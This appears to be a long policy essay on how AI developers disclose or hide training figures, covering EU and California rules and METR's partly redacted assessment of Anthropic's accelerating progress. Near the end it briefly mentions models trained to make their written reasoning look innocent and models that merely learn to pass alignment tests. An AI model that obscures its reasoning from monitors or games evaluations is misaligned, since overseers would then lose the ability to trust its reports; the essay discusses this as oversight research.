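For a single number, a developer can publish just the band, as some European Union disclosure forms already allow for the size of training data. How much the band hides depends on what else is public. Suppose the developer of the example run publishes its exact training compute, 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and puts its token count between 10 and 50 trillion. The 6ND rule then gives the two extremes for the number of parameters:

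(4.8 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 5 × 10¹³) = 1.6 × 10¹¹

(4.8 × 10²⁵) / (6 × 10¹³) = 8 × 10¹¹

A rival learns that the model has between 160 and 800 billion parameters. If the developer had also reported compute only as a range, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the rival would learn only that the model has between 33 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

The developer should fix the edges of the bands before the run. If it centers a band on the true value afterward, such as 16 to 24 trillion tokens, it reveals that value as the midpoint. Wide bands make it hard for an auditor to check declared figures against each other, because almost any plausible model size would fit them. If a legal threshold lies inside a band, the auditor can't tell whether the run passed it, so it makes sense to put an edge at each threshold.

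A developer can hide its totals by disclosing only growth rates, such as that its new model used four times as much compute as the last one. A regulator could follow the trend but could not apply an absolute threshold or compare the size of different companies' runs, because small and enormous runs can both grow fourfold. If a rival learns the total for any one run, it can also calculate the totals for all the others in the series. For example, if the previous run used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the new one used 4.8 × 10²⁵.

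An index that sets the first year to 100 has the same weakness, but it can hide more if it mixes several quantities. If an index gives equal weight to compute and tokens, a rise from 100 to 150 could mean that compute doubled while tokens stayed the same, or that both grew by half. An auditor can't tell which happened, but a rival who already knows the growth in tokens can work out the growth in compute by subtracting the tokens' share.

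### Yes-or-no answers

Often a regulator only needs to know whether a run passed a threshold. A single yes or no reveals little, but the answers add up quickly if each question depends on the previous answer. Suppose outsiders know only that the example run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, a hundredfold range. Five questions are enough to find its compute to within about 15%:

| Question (in units of 10²⁵ operations) | Answer | Remaining range |
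|---|---|---|
| More than 1.00? | Yes | 1.00 to 10.0 |
| More than 3.16? | Yes | 3.16 to 10.0 |
| More than 5.62? | No | 3.16 to 5.62 |
| More than 4.22? | Yes | 4.22 to 5.62 |
| More than 4.87? | No | 4.22 to 4.87 |

Each question halves the range on a logarithmic scale, so the final upper bound is 100^(1/32), or about 1.15, times the lower bound. This is more precise than an estimate from the number of chips and days, which could be off by a quarter.

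Fixing the questions in advance prevents such a search. Five thresholds spaced evenly on the same scale would leave a range whose upper end is about 2.2 times its lower end, whatever the answers. Regulators in several countries could still narrow the range by accident if they used different thresholds and published the results.

An auditor who gets only a yes or no can't see how close a run came to the limit. A run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and one a tenth that size would both count as below 10²⁶, so a developer could repeatedly train just under the limit without the auditor noticing. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations also leaves it unclear how close those models came.

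### Delay and code names

Publishing an exact figure may do a developer little harm once its methods have changed. A delay of a year or two would still let an auditor check the developer's earlier statements, but the auditor would get the figure too late to intervene in the run or the model's release. The delay also wouldn't hide the current figure if the developer published growth rates immediately, because readers could multiply the old figure by the growth since then.

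Code names can hide the identity of a supplier or dataset while showing where it recurs. Reiss and colleagues describe several ways to assign them, including random numbers and keyed hashes. A keyed hash is a scrambled string computed from the name and a secret key. If the hash used no key, a rival could hash the name of every likely supplier and look for a match.

With consistent code names, an auditor could see that one supplier provided 3% of the pretraining data and 10% of the fine-tuning data, but could not check the licence without learning who the supplier was. The size of the share could still reveal the supplier to a rival. Generating the code names with a different key for each model would stop rivals from following a supplier from one model to the next, but auditors without the keys could not follow it either.

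### What Google hid in its cluster records

Companies that run large computing clusters have already used many of these devices. In November 2011, Google released a trace (a detailed record of jobs and resource use) covering 29 days on about 11,000 machines. The company wanted academics to work on realistic scheduling problems. It worried more about revealing its hardware and software than about personal data, because the trace contained little of the latter.

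Google replaced the names of jobs and users with keyed hashes. It turned software versions into ranks, so that versions 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0 became 1, 2 and 3. It rescaled memory and processor capacity so that the largest machine had a value of 1, and reduced the precision of the figures. It left out machines reserved for particular users or purposes. Google relied on its choice of cluster to protect the most sensitive secrets. Releasing records from only one cluster hid the size of the whole fleet. Choosing an older cluster avoided exposing unusual hardware, and because it ran a mixture of services, no especially sensitive service, such as advertising, dominated the records.

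Rescaling was the weakest of these protections. Many programs use exactly one processor core, so a chart of processor use has a spike at that level. A reader who recognises the spike can convert all the other values back into cores. Reiss and colleagues found that the spike was still visible when they grouped the measurements into steps of a fifth of a core. Google released the data knowing that rescaling would probably not hide processor use.

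More elaborate disguises have weaknesses too. If a company stretches some parts of the scale more than others but also publishes sums, readers can use the sums to work out how it distorted the values. If it adds noise, they can average it out over similar tasks. Dates can help too, since a burst of failed tasks on the day of a well-known Gmail outage could identify Gmail's jobs even under a hashed name.

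### Traces from AI clusters

The records of AI clusters contain similar clues. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers six months of work on 4,704 chips at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where most jobs used a single chip. If the laboratory had rescaled its chip counts, a reader could have assumed that the most common value meant one chip and used it to calculate the real counts.

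But the laboratory published the hardware details and made its traces public. In one of its two clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs but 94% of chip time, while evaluation accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time. Commercial developers usually keep this division of compute secret, and outsiders can infer more from it when they know the size of the cluster. This cluster had 2,416 Nvidia A100 chips. If they had all been busy for the full six months at 40% of their peak speed, pretraining would have used about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the example run.

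Alibaba has concentrated on hiding identities. The company disguised the identifiers of users, clusters and tenants in Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023*, which covers two weeks on a cluster of more than 800 servers. It also disguised user and job names in a two-month trace from 2020, covering more than 6,000 chips, that Weng, Xiao and colleagues studied in *MLaaS in the Wild*. Researchers could still use that trace to study reliability. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025) predicts how each job will end from its settings and first five minutes of performance data, without needing anyone's name.

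Companies also disagree about which totals are worth hiding. Google avoided revealing the size of its fleet, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Alibaba, state that their six-month trace covers 155,410 chips and jobs from 81 departments.

An auditor looking for an undeclared training run could learn a lot from a trace without names. In the Shanghai cluster where pretraining dominated, jobs on at least 256 chips used more than 96% of the chip time, so the largest runs would stand out by their size and duration, though the auditor would not know what they were for. Reiss and colleagues warn that researchers have the same problem when job names are disguised, and often can't tell whether a pattern is general or specific to one company.

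Errors are also harder to find in disguised data. Before releasing its trace, Google compared it with a second internal record and found faults in its conversion program and its monitoring system. Reiss and colleagues think outside users might never have been able to find these faults.

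## What the law requires developers to record and disclose

European Union law uses several of these methods. The public gets figures in wide bands, national authorities get rounded figures, and a central regulator with a duty of confidentiality can ask for more exact ones. American state laws leave developers much more choice.

### Who gets which figure in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the European market to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is one of the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must still publish the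 summary.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet the documentation duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to recording everything listed in its *Model Documentation Form*. The form has separate columns for different recipients: the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), national authorities, and downstream companies that build the model into their own products.

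The table shows the minimum precision for each recipient, with the example run's figures in brackets. The last column comes from the Commission's separate template for the public summary.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures (4.0 × 10¹¹) | One of eight bands (100–500 billion) | Same band | None |
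| Training data | Two significant figures (2.0 × 10¹³ tokens) | One significant figure (2 × 10¹³ tokens) | None | One of three bands (more than 10 trillion tokens) |
| Training compute | Two significant figures (4.8 × 10²⁵) | Order of magnitude (10²⁵) | None | None |
| Training time | One significant figure, in days and chip-days (70 days, 1 × 10⁶ chip-days) | One of four bands (1–3 months) | None | None |
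| Energy | Two significant figures (4.6 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours) | Same figure | None | None |

The AI Office can check the parameters, tokens and compute against each other with the 6ND rule. Chip-days offer a weaker check. The example run used about 1.38 million chip-days, which rounds to one million at one significant figure. An official using the rounded figure would calculate a utilisation of 56% instead of 40%. That is above the usual range for large runs, so the official might wrongly suspect that the developer had left out some chips.

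Rounding a training run's compute to a power of ten hides little from national authorities, because they can get the energy figure at full precision. From that figure and the type of chip, an official can estimate the example run's compute at 3.6 to 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

A rival can become a downstream company by building a product on the model, and would then learn that the example run's model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters. It would also learn from the public summary that the run used more than 10 trillion tokens, so the compute must be at least 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This loose lower limit does not hold for a mixture-of-experts model, because developers report total parameters on the form rather than the number used for each token.

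The AI Office receives these figures only if it requests them. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for what its task strictly requires. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information and to keep the records secure. Signatories keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, so the Office can still ask about a run long after it ends.

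Developers also write short explanations on the form, with recommended lengths of 400 words on the training process, 300 on how they obtained and selected data, and 200 on how and why they made their main design choices. The form has no field for loss, hardware interruptions, the percentage of data from each source or counts of cheating. Developers of models with systemic risk have further documentation duties under the code's chapter on safety and security.

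### What goes into the public summary

The size bands in the public summary are very wide. For text, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) offers a choice of less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The upper end of the middle band is 10,000 times the lower end. A run on 100 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as the example run's 20 trillion. For images the dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. A developer can give an approximate size in another unit instead.

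To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires more detail about some sources than others. A developer must name every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of its kind (such as text or images) used in training. For content licensed from rights holders, the developer only has to state that it has licences and what kinds of content they cover. A publisher that supplied 3% of the example run's text under licence would therefore not be named. The developer names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known, and describes the rest in general terms. The section on user data does not cover customers' data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose, and the developer does not have to disclose the exact mixture of sources.

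The rules for scraped web pages are more demanding. The developer must name its crawlers (the programs that collect pages), describe how they treat paywalls and opt-out signals, and list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper could look for its own site on the list, but for unlisted domains the Commission only recommends that developers answer rights holders who ask. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the data.

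### How developers have complied

The leading developers largely ignored the template for the first few months. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The French developer Mistral included a section on data in its technical documentation, but that section also fell far short of the required detail.

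In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report searching for these summaries in January 2026. They found five, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five on up to 242 items, giving each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighting important questions more heavily. They graded transparency (how clear, complete and correct the information is) separately from usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it).

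| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Microsoft had not labelled its document as the legally required summary, though its structure closely matched the template. When answering whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft stated that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Bria received good grades, but it trains only on licensed data, about which the template asks very little, and the scoring leaves out questions that don't apply. A summary can therefore get a high grade while containing few facts.

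The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Some large developers published summaries before enforcement began. By the summer, Maynard had counted summaries for eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta (*EU AI Act training transparency*).

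The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the January study's researchers work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and thought that another 20 models lacked one. The lab reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't state which version. Each version covers a different period, so a reader couldn't work out which pages the model was trained on.

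In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others concerned safety and security. Companies risk fines if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the requests as the end of a very cooperative period in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

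By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, including some for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had joined MiniMax, the only Chinese developer with a summary in August. Quality had improved much less than coverage. For transparency, the lab gives OpenAI's and Google's summaries C+ and Anthropic's C or C+. For usefulness, it gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's D+ and Google's C. The few A grades for transparency all go to smaller European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

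The total of 80 makes compliance look broader than it is. Twelve of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade are Microsoft's, and some of those cover models from 2023, which don't need a summary until August 2027. The lab lists 46 models with missing summaries, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the 46 may not need their own summary, because the Commission lets models share one if the content would be identical.

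### California's AB 2013

California's Generative Artificial Intelligence: Training Data Transparency Act, known as AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems made available to the public since January 2022, including substantially modified versions of other companies' models. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. A legal analysis published by Mondaq lists its twelve categories:

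1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be in general ranges, with estimates for datasets that keep changing
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
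8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
10. the period in which the data was collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data, which a program generates

The law doesn't define "high-level summary", and as of early 2026 no official guidance explained how much detail would be enough. The law also doesn't set the ranges for reporting data size, so one developer could report "trillions of tokens" and another "10 to 20 trillion", which would make comparison difficult.

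OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general categories, such as public web data, data from partners, user data and synthetic data, and named no specific datasets. OpenAI said that its data includes material that "may be protected by copyright". This is true of almost any large collection of web text, so a copyright holder learns nothing from it. Anthropic explained somewhat more, for example that it gathers public web pages with its own crawler.

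The AI developer xAI sued California's attorney general over the law. The company argues that forcing it to publish trade secrets takes its private property without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*).

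### Redactions in safety documents, and the missing federal duty

Two other state laws concern safety documents rather than training data. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model of this kind, and the largest companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require them to publish training statistics. The example run would fall below the threshold. Most Claude models released in 2026 would too, if the compute figures Anthropic disclosed cover all the training the law counts.

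Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Such explanations would help METR's readers, who did not know whether Anthropic had removed a passage for commercial or safety reasons. But the rule covers only the documents that SB 53 requires, and METR's assessment was voluntary.

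The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety protocols. But the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could see the protocol on request, with only the redactions federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December under an agreement to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the final wording may differ.

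A proposed federal reporting requirement would have addressed training runs more directly. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department adopted a final rule, and no general federal requirement had replaced it by the end of that year. In December 2025, Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

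### Do public summaries destroy trade secrets?

Developers regard how they choose, combine and clean their data as a secret, and publishing it permanently ends that secrecy. Industry groups have warned that detailed disclosures would let competitors reconstruct a training strategy or imitate it with similar datasets. The concern has some basis in European law, which can protect a combination even when each component is well known.

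But neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose their full training recipe. The EU template leaves out the proportions, the processing details and the names of licensors, and its size bands are too wide to help a rival estimate anything. Its list of domains reveals more, though a rival that runs its own crawler can already find the largest websites. The list would mainly be useful to website owners as evidence. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be vague about their data. Developers may therefore worry more about helping claimants than about helping competitors, and trade-secret law is a weak argument for withholding evidence from claimants.

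California's first category, the sources or owners of the datasets, is harder to disclose without revealing secrets, because a complete answer would name licensors. OpenAI and Anthropic answered in general terms instead. If that is enough to comply, xAI would lose very little by answering the same way, which weakens its claim that the state is taking its property. Requiring names would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's argument.

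In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that well-funded companies should be able to publish a proper summary if small open-source teams can. This is a good answer to complaints about the workload, but a weaker one to concerns about trade secrets, because a team that already publishes its data has no secrets in that data to protect.

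### Are the summaries too coarse to be useful?

Other critics think the laws require too little. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. The criticism is justified for frontier models, because most of them probably fall in the top range for text, so the range hardly distinguishes one from another.

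Orr's more basic criticism is that even a complete list of a dataset's contents wouldn't explain why the developer chose them, or give people a way to contest the choice. For example, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't disclose how their crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Developers also write their documentation afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides improvised decisions. Orr compares the existing statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, similarly argues that policies meant to work like nutrition labels for AI pay too little attention to research on which disclosures are effective.

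The European Commission replies that the public summary has a narrower purpose. The Act calls for it to be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", so that copyright holders and others can exercise their rights. Maynard adds that even coarse answers become more useful when readers can compare developers.

Much of the vagueness also comes from how developers fill in the template. A summary with the full list of domains, the names of the crawlers and the version of Common Crawl would let a publisher judge whether a developer had probably used its pages. The AI Office could demand all this under the current rules. Stricter enforcement would therefore address many of the complaints from copyright holders, but not Orr's objection that the reasons stay hidden.

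European law requires developers to record some of the reasons for their decisions. In the Model Documentation Form, developers explain how they selected their data and why they made their main design choices, which is close to what Orr wants to know. But developers write these answers themselves, and the answers can be as short as a few hundred words. Only regulators can request the answers, and regulators have to keep the developer's trade secrets confidential.

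## How outside evaluators use internal training figures

European and American law requires developers to disclose almost nothing about how fast their models are improving, or why. Outside evaluators can study these questions only if a developer agrees to open its records, and the developer usually keeps some control over what the evaluators publish. The fullest example so far is METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR said it had unprecedented access.

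### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop it. It reasoned that extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly sped up the development of better AI. METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Other inputs would therefore have to increase very fast to double the pace.

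METR's team worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's time at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over the eleven weeks, or about half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

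Anthropic redacted the detailed description of what METR saw but allowed a summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The table groups the main items by the question they help answer.

| Internal figures | Question |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and the cost of attempting them | Has progress sped up? |
| Training compute in each area | Did faster growth in compute cause it? |
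| Efficiency of algorithms, data and chips; past strength of models in pretraining and reinforcement learning | Did better methods cause it? |
| Number of staff; advances credited to particular people | Did hiring cause it? |
| Spending on AI agents, lines of code, surveys of staff | How much does AI help? |
| Internal documents on autonomous research | Can AI do the research without people? |

Almost everything in the table is an aggregate statistic. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The assessment therefore shows how much evaluators can learn from summaries of a developer's whole series of runs, provided they can also question the people who produced them.

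Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data and commenting on METR's work. METR believes they are the company's best-informed people on measuring the acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misreadings, but it also means METR often depended on the company to explain its own figures.

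### How much faster the models improved

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Someone who saw only released models would have found a smaller change. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. A rival could learn from even these few dates that Anthropic was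 completing a new model every month or two.

METR placed unreleased models on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could first use them. If every model were released after the same delay, using internal dates for all of them would not change the slope of the line. But some models are never released, so a timeline of public releases would leave them out.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choices about which models to include and how to convert benchmark results into points. The conversion depends on how difficult the tasks are relative to one another, since solving the hardest tasks is a large advance only if they are much harder than the rest. Under different assumptions about difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Including models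 from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

At the bottom of that range, there would be almost no acceleration, so METR's overall judgement also depends on evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some colleagues disagreed with their conclusion. The newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast.

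The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and an answer that a program or person can check. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks, so scores on them may rise faster than the ability to do open-ended work. But METR also saw evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

### What caused the acceleration

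METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the pace of progress to double. Anthropic's compute may still have grown a great deal, but compute that grows by the same factor every year contributes steadily to progress and cannot explain the acceleration.

Internal figures mattered most for this finding. Suppose a developer's compute grew fourfold in a year. An outsider who knew the first year's figure exactly, but the second only to within a factor of three, could put the growth anywhere from 1.3-fold to 12-fold, a range too wide to show whether growth had sped up. METR could look at the company's own series instead. Readers cannot repeat the check because Anthropic considers compute and training information too commercially sensitive to publish (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

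METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, assuming the causes do not reinforce one another. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews show why. In one that Brinsa describes, a researcher said that setting up a single idea used to take a day or two, so the team skipped some experiments. With AI's help, they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. For now, people lead most of the research and use AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working on its own will soon contribute more.

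In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered them with little effort. Even if the answers were right, the company would not develop models 12 times as fast. Suppose half of the time needed to develop a model consists of people's work and the other half of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the whole process becomes

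1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.85

times as fast. The polls and the index can therefore both be roughly right, although the example doesn't show that they are.

METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, which is the part readers would most need to judge how long the acceleration might last.

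### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR could compare it with a private version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

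"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but also of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Like a band with an upper limit of two, the published wording hid how close the figure was to that limit.

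The edge mattered here because Anthropic had set its early-warning threshold at the same place. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong page about the August report, quotes the threshold's definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In its companion review, METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. That review covered the models that existed on 15 July, whereas the November estimate of 1.9 includes later models, so the estimate cannot show by itself that the August statement was misleading. The private August figures are better evidence because Anthropic had them when it wrote the public version.

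The definition also leaves room for disagreement, because the result depends on the baseline as much as on the measurements. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI to some extent. If AI had sped up their work by 10% on average in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 would be about 2.1 against a baseline without AI. If the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI caused, the figure would be lower. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

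In an earlier case, Anthropic's report of February 2026 relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) checked the summary of the survey against its source and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 20 people, such a mistake would move the result by five percentage points. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and concluded that it was little evidence of the overall level of risk.

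METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons. By the time of the review, further tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field suggested that it could not do so. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

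### What Anthropic removed, and why

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence before publication.

The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. Some entries are vague because a clear description would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide. The table shows readers which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they cannot judge how strong that evidence is. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic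 were unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish justified the redactions by citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of helping others go faster. These reasons apply most strongly to the causes of the acceleration. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, he wrote that Anthropic had decided against sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup". A list of the changes that had improved training would save a rival many experiments. The argument is weaker for figures that show only how fast the models are improving, and Anthropic let METR publish some of those. McCandlish called the decision a trade-off that the company was still assessing, and promised a separate analysis of the speed of progress inside Anthropic.

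OpenAI weakened the commercial argument 17 days later by publishing its pretraining losses. But it released none of the compute, data or methods behind them, so critics can cite its example to argue for publishing results but not how they were achieved. Anthropic published a loss curve in December. The curve may overlap with what the company had redacted a month earlier, because METR's data had included how strong Anthropic's models had been in pretraining.

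Readers of the November assessment still have to trust METR on the most important points. They cannot check that compute grew no faster than before, that AI caused most of the acceleration, or that no bottleneck is close. They also have to trust Anthropic, because METR worked from records the company supplied and might not have noticed a false total. METR says that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence.

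Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of reliance is a poor basis for safety standards. Financial auditors check structured claims against settled rules, but the study of whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the tests. If experts disagree about what the evidence means, outsiders learn much less from one group's verdict than they would from the evidence itself.

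This is a strong argument for publishing more, but it doesn't settle how much. A full account of why Anthropic's models are improving faster could speed up its competitors, and Cotra herself worries that AI is already advancing too quickly. Several independent teams, given the evidence under a duty of confidentiality, could test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors. thezvi prefers the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

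### Lighter forms of access

Most evaluations involve much less information. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model and its development that METR could not settle by testing. Such answers affect how an evaluator interprets the test results. For example, a model's written reasoning is good evidence of its intentions only if training did not reward it for making that reasoning look innocent.

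OpenAI reviewed METR's findings before METR published them. Lucas Sato of METR later listed METR's redactions: further details and specific wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and considered the review reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

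A checklist exposes very little of the training log, since most answers could be a sentence or a plain yes or no. But the evaluator has only the developer's word, and the developer may be wrong without knowing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both later reported that they had accidentally exposed models' reasoning to the grading program, so at some points either company could have given an honest but incorrect answer to a question about this. An evaluator who asked for the share of episodes affected, and for the search that produced the figure, would have a better chance of finding such a mistake.

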